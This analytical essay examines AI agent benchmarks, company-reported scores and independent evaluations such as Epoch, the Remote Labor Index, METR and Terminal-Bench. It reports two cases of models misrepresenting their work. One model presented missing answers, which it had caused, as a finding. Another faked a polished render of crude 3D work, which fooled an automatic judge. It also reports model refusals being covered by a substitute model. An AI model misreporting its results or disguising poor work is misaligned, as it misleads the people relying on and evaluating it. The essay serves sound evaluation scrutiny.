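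Epoch scored the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the October round, meeting 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

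The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. A careless person might do the same, but Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer had made a clean, simple one.

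Models could also suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. METR saw something similar when it asked models to design evaluations.

A model that scores 65% on a task may save less than 65% of the time a person would spend on it, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones and someone has to find and fix the faults. Redoing the graph from scratch might be quicker than correcting it.

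Epoch's test is small and covers one employer with high standards. It also becomes harder over time, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. The average score could therefore stay flat for a year while agents took over more of the organisation's work.

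It would help to know how employees' own first drafts score, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected even some human-written code that their projects had accepted. If Epoch's staff would also miss some criteria on their first attempt, 100% is a harsh standard for a model that gets no feedback.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid for. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), its 240 projects span 23 fields, come from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, and have a combined value of more than $144,000. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, along with realistic pictures of the ring in two kinds of gold.

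Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The newest scores, for models from the first half of 2026, come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

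| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge | Budget per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Not given | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | $50 |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Its lead is too large to be luck, but the Center for AI Safety gave it three times the budget because it costs more per token, and that may have helped. The five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is too small to rank them.

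新智元 reported a slightly higher initial score for Fable 5, 16.1%. American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. If the agent had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The later score suggests that it passed three of them.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year also reflects better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. They also had a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The earlier set-up probably caused some of the early failures, so the rise in scores may overstate how much the models improved.

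The Center for AI Safety had calibrated the automatic judge for older models, and it worked well on them. But it passed more than twice as many of the newer models' projects as people did. It could not reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of its 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model to see that it is crude and untextured.

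OpenAI's internal figures also depend on an AI grader. Grading is easier here in one respect, because a researcher's later messages often show whether the work was good. But an error as large as the one found on the freelance projects would greatly change the 46% figure, and a grader that becomes more lenient as the work looks more polished would exaggerate the improvement since March.

### Long tasks that are not harder

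On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success stays flat or rises slightly as tasks take humans longer. Agents still cannot do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore does not calculate a time horizon for the index.

The human times could explain part of this. Freelancers reported their own hours, sometimes long after the work, and received an average of $41 for supplying an old project. But according to Brand and Burnham, the reported times match fairly well with the fees the freelancers had charged. The average is 29 hours and the median is 11.5, so a few very long projects pull up the average.

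Brand and Burnham also compare the index with two other tests of office work. APEX-Agents has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations. The table shows the best scores as of February 2026, which are now out of date.

| Test | Average human time | Best score | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% | A model with a list of required facts |
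| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% | Experts, who compare it with a person's work |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% | Experts, who compare it with a person's work |

The test with the shortest tasks does not have the highest score. APEX-Agents buries the relevant documents among unrelated files, and its creators revised the tasks to make them hard for models. GDPval supplies only what the agent needs, and its tasks are mostly research and writing. The Remote Labor Index favours multimedia because its creators chose projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening. A company that wanted to know if an agent could prepare its sales quotes would learn more from GDPval than from a time horizon.

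### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues from company data that METR's chart, and the forecasts people base on it, greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Comparing horizons at 80% success for matched models, Naam finds that METR's is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. The ratio is 41 for Google, which published data on its own use of AI in the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

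Naam estimates the horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR did not measure them. A separate estimate, for the best models available on 1 September, is 26.7 hours at 80% success, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same company figures throughout, the matched METR horizons were a little over six hours.

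The estimate of 26.7 hours is probably too high. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and METR's usual gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would put its 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more plausible.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. The check treats 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands and fits METR's curve to the October results. From the shorter band to the longer, success falls from 46% to 35%, so the log-odds fall from −0.16 to −0.62, or by 0.46 per doubling of task length. The curve reaches 50% at 2.2 hours, about a third of a doubling below 2.8. An 80% success rate means log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches after another three halvings, at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives the first column here.

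| | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Sixteen minutes is close to Naam's figure, though it comes from extending the curve far below the shorter band. Naam also claims that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen slowly. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times, doubling every five months. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which holds down the 80% figure, as it can in METR's results. At 50% success, progress on OpenAI's tasks was somewhat slower than METR's doubling every 3.6 months.

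### Three objections

One of the three objections in Naam's post is that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work, or for a fix to code that isn't broken. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were like this, no agent could succeed at more than 80%, however short the tasks were, and the 80% horizon would be meaningless. Removing that fifth from the October figures would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, which would still leave a gap of about twelvefold.

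Another objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index is the wrong measure to convert into a horizon, because it partly reflects mathematics and METR's tasks are mostly software. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Using the software score would shorten its estimated horizon, but the effect should be modest, because the two-point difference is only half of Astra's overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. By late October, Astra's overall score from Epoch had risen to 169, a larger change than switching to the software score would make.

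The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam uses. This could matter for the ratios of 133 and 177, which involve the best models from any company. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare each company's data with an estimate for a matching model. Public scores don't show a large lead for Anthropic. Lee gives Anthropic's Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, two points below Astra's, and a software score three points above Astra's.

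Anthropic's internal figures can't settle the question because they measure something different from OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if a person gives it only a general instruction and oversees it while it does most of the work. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by human time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, while OpenAI's is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. An agent that was given a quarter of the work and succeeded every time would score about 25% on Anthropic's measure and 100% on OpenAI's.

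### Whose hours?

The biggest problem, which none of the three objections addresses, is that OpenAI and METR may not mean the same thing by a two-hour task. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. The September report defines OpenAI's bands by the time "a human" would take, but it is unclear whether that person already knows the company's code.

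If the estimates are for an experienced OpenAI researcher, a task in the two-hour range could take one of METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. At 50% success, the uncorrected gap is smaller. METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October rates, and the same correction would reduce that gap to less than fourfold or possibly eliminate it. If the estimates are for a newcomer, this correction doesn't apply.

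Two other differences are harder to quantify. OpenAI's researchers presumably avoid delegating work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the agent's success rate on all research tasks of a given length would be lower than the published rate, and the true gap would be larger. The second difference would make the gap smaller. METR gives an agent a complete task and lets it finish, while a researcher may step in after changing their mind or out of impatience. OpenAI's unaided rate would exclude such a run even if the agent was about to succeed.

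Some of the gap is very likely real. METR's analysis found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length, and Epoch's models failed at work that was graded without reference to human hours. But calculating a ratio of 33 means treating two kinds of hour as the same. OpenAI could measure the difference by timing a few newly hired engineers on a sample of the tasks its researchers have already delegated.

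## What developers publish and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks come from private work that outsiders cannot rerun. Scores on public benchmarks should be easier to check, because anyone can download the tasks. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, is a useful example because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported scores on the same version of it when they released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the same week of September 2026.

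### A test that keeps changing

Each Terminal-Bench task has its own computing environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the agent's result. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks and reports that no agent had reached 65%. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 82%, according to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. In July, Shaw released a harder version with tasks from fields such as finance and engineering, and labelled it an alpha because the tasks would keep changing (*Terminal-Bench 3.0*, 2026).

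Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench followed within weeks. Its developers gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely reach. They repaired 19 tasks and removed eight: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to do, two with publicly available solutions, and two with other unresolved problems. That left 66 tasks.

These changes altered the ranking. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, practically a tie. On version 4.0, Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5 scored 44.5%.

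The removed tasks explain very little of Fable 5's rise. Its 33.8% on version 3.0 is about 25 of 74 tasks, presumably including the two removed tasks that every model always solved. Without those two, it would have solved at most 23 of the remaining 66, or 35%. The other nine or ten points must come from the longer time limits, the repaired tasks and chance. Sol used fewer tokens per run than Fable 5, so the old time limits probably lowered Sol's score less. A score reported without a version number could therefore belong to either of two quite different rankings.

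### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

OpenAI lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for GPT-6 Astra and several rivals in its announcement of the model. Anthropic describes its test of Fable 5.1 in the system card, a long technical report released with the model. The table shows what each company discloses about the scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, came out in the same week, and its score here comes from OpenAI's table.

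| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 57.9% | 55.8% | 19.1% |
| Version | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harness | Not given | Claude Code, in its "bare" mode | Not given |
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any setting | Maximum | Best result at any setting |
| Time limit | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Token limit | Not given | Context window of up to a million; no total given | Not given |
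| Attempts per task | Not given | 15 | Not given |
| Excluded tasks | Not given | None | Not given |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not given |

Both companies may have used the benchmark's standard eight hours, which would fill one row. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that it used all 66 tasks, but it reports 990 runs, which is 15 per task.

The other scores in OpenAI's row are also hard to trace. The figure for Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's own, and those for Fable 5 and Sol match the public leaderboard. The row lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.6%, but Anthropic measured 52.3% and gives the leaderboard's figure as 51.8%. The difference is trivial, but a reader can't tell where the 52.6% came from.

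Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 2.1 points, or between one and two tasks. Anthropic puts the standard error of its scores at 1.6 to 2 points, but OpenAI gives none for Astra. If OpenAI made five attempts per task, as the leaderboard did for the Claude models, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for Astra and 3.1 for the difference between the two models. The lead could then easily be due to chance.

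Even this is too generous if the aim is to compare the models on command-line work in general. Anthropic's error matches the formula √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) for 990 independent runs, but 15 runs of one task are far from independent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test with 70 tasks, Anthropic reports an error of 3.5 to 4.5 points from a similar number of runs. It explains that each model solves two-thirds of those tasks either nearly always or almost never, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. Running the same tasks more times would therefore hardly reduce the error.

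The effort settings differ too. Anthropic fixed the effort at maximum, while OpenAI took the best result from any level. Suppose a model does equally well at five levels and each score has an error of two points. The best of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average, which is more than Astra's lead. The bias is smaller if one level really is better than the rest. "Maximum" effort also isn't standardized across companies, because each harness defines its own levels. According to Epoch AI, some harnesses also adjust the effort in ways that a tester can't control or see.

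The order of the top two is therefore uncertain. Both are clearly ahead of Sol, which is about 20 points behind Astra, and no plausible difference in settings would bring Gemini 3.8 Flash level with them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI lists Astra at 64.6% and Fable 5.1 at 52.6%. The same cells are blank for this benchmark, but the gap is large enough that Astra is probably better.

### When a second model steps in

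Anthropic's system card also reports a score for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable but with fewer safeguards. Mythos scored 60.9%, ahead of Astra. It presumably scored five points higher than Fable because the safeguards stopped or hindered Fable on some tasks.

The right figure to compare with Astra's depends on which safeguards were active when OpenAI tested Astra. OpenAI reports that it switched off Astra's production safeguards for two hacking tests, but doesn't say whether it did so for Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's table generally uses Fable's own scores, but for two other tests it lists Mythos's scores in the Fable columns, with a footnote explaining this.

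Refusals also make it unclear which model earned a score. When Fable refuses a request, a weaker Claude model can take over. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this happened in 23 of 267 attempts in an outside test on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score was 85.02% with the substitute's successes and 79.03% without them, so 16 of the 23 attempts succeeded. On SRE Bench, a test of taking finished programs apart, a substitute helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and excluding those lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

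The same thing happened in Anthropic's own tests of the earlier Fable 5. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Fable 5's 84.3% on version 2.1 includes the 20.9% of runs in which it refused and Claude Opus 4.8 took over. A customer whose work goes to the substitute automatically would care about the higher number. Mythos is a better guide to Fable's own ability, because a refusal doesn't show that a model can't do the task.

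### How well the scores hold up

Outsiders who have used the same set-up have mostly confirmed the companies' numbers. On the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Opus 5 scores half a point lower than Anthropic reported and Fable 5 scores two and a half points higher. Both differences are within the expected noise. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the leaderboard's runs, along with Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute, so it is not financially independent of the companies it ranks. But the grants come from competitors, and the data from the runs are public.

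Companies also have a reason to test a rival's model badly, but Anthropic did not do so in one case that can be checked. R&D World reports that Anthropic got about 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, while the leaderboard's own reproduction had given it 81%. GPT-5.5's lead over the Claude models did narrow or reverse, but this was because every model was run with the same harness.

Results on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, are less reassuring. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader and scores adjusted for length, and got 58.1% for Fable 5.1, 60.9% for Fable 5 and 56.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic had reported 62.1%, 63.3% and 59.8%, which are 2.4 to 4.0 points higher. The two companies may well have scored the answers differently, and OpenAI says it followed the test's intended procedure. Astra's score of 63.4% is 5.3 points above OpenAI's figure for Fable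 5.1 but only 1.3 points above Anthropic's.

Small differences in instructions can matter just as much. FrontierCode checks whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, and fails any change that touches files outside the task. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief and avoid unneeded comments reduced these failures, but reported its score without that instruction because the official test doesn't include it. OpenAI gave Astra a message asking for clean, mergeable code and no unrelated tidying. OpenAI says it did not optimise this message for the test and that its Codex product includes a similar one. Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. Both choices are defensible and were disclosed, but the 0.9-point difference doesn't show which model writes better code.

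### Which tests go in the table

In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that the coding scores from that week's releases, taken at face value, would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not believe this ranking and blamed the way companies publish scores, with very little information about the harness, prompts or method.

Launch tables from the following weeks were just as hard to reconcile. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on 15 of 17 benchmarks in Google's own chart (ClawBeat, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 or its sibling Mythos 5.2 led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's chart (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both counts can be accurate because the companies chose different tests, Anthropic's models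 were newer, and several lines in Anthropic's chart have no score for Carbon.

Where Carbon does appear, the settings don't always match. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort level and Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. More effort would not necessarily have raised Carbon's score, since Fable 5.2 scored lower at its highest level, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the one below. On a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, the companies didn't use the same tasks.

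Companies publish some results that are bad for them. Anthropic's chart includes Carbon's win on business automation, and its Fable 5.1 system card has several tests on which the new model lost to an older one. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, behind Sol's 72.7%. Anthropic discusses that result in the body of the card but leaves it out of the summary table, which is all most people see. The table also leaves out CursorBench, where Fable 5.1 came first, so the DeepSWE omission isn't clear evidence that Anthropic is hiding failures.

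A developer may also change a test for good reasons but make its score impossible to compare with others. ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden checks, and it lifted the six-hour time limit. An agent shouldn't lose marks for failing a check that the original program also fails, but the changes mean that Fable 5.1's 87.6% can't be compared with scores on the official version.

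A developer's knowledge of its own model can greatly raise the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Willison reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with the test's default harness. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from one step to the next, which a customer's software could also do. The run with OpenAI's harness cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the default.

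An outside group can avoid these problems by running every model on its own tasks. Proximal did this for FrontierSWE and Cursor for CursorBench, and Anthropic reprinted both sets of results in its system card. The research firm SemiAnalysis did the same with GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering, and judged Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Developers rarely include such criticism of their own models in launch tables.

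### Outside evaluators depend on the companies

Independent testing is slow and expensive, and the companies control much of what evaluators can see. Princeton has stopped adding models to its leaderboard, and in October 2026 its team disclosed having overstated costs. The error doesn't affect the success rates, but it casts doubt on the leaderboard's price comparisons, including the ninefold gap on Online-Mind2Web.

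METR's time-horizon tests take a week or more per model and leave out some important models. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR takes no payment from the companies for evaluating their models, but it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens. A company could withdraw both if it disliked METR's findings.

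METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release shows how limited a quick evaluation can be. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, which involves training a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. Because the conclusion relies on Anthropic's answers, it is only partly independent, even if those answers were accurate.

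METR got much deeper access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen interviews and used internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

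Readers can check only part of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. The report also lists the important kinds of evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

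The hidden evidence matters because the result is close to a cutoff that Anthropic uses. In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its risk threshold for automated research. One was that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Together, these figures would put the pace due to AI at about 1.8 times the old one, just short of a doubling. But METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, so the speedup due to AI could be below or above a doubling.

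METR's staff found the evidence less reassuring than Anthropic did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version. That seems a reasonable way to protect trade secrets without asking the public to take the conclusion on trust.

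### Rules for comparable reporting

Some of the blank cells in the Terminal-Bench table would be easy to fill, and the benchmark's developers have started to provide ways to do so. Since version 4.0, testers can use the version number to decide what to do with old results. A change in the first number means they must run the agents again, because the tasks or computing resources have changed. A change in the second means they only need to regrade the existing runs, for instance because a grader was too strict. A change in the third doesn't affect the scores. When a company cites "4.0" for its new model, readers can tell that the score isn't comparable with a rival's score on 3.0.

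The same team stores leaderboard runs in a common format on its Harbor Hub site. A reader with results for each task could compare two models task by task on the same 66 tasks, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether the tasks happened to be easy or hard. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* republishes the scores along with each agent's effort setting, tokens and total cost. These formats cover only runs that someone uploads, and a single percentage in a launch announcement doesn't let readers compare results by task.

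AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, and the testing guidance issued by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both voluntary. METR's November reports on Anthropic already give the facts a reader most needs about an outside evaluation: who paid, what the evaluators could see, who could edit the text, and whether the conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

The companies' release reports have no common format, and the level of detail can vary even within one announcement. OpenAI leaves out most of its Terminal-Bench settings, but it explains in a footnote that a step limit held GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.5% on one hacking test and that the model scored 11.5% with looser limits.
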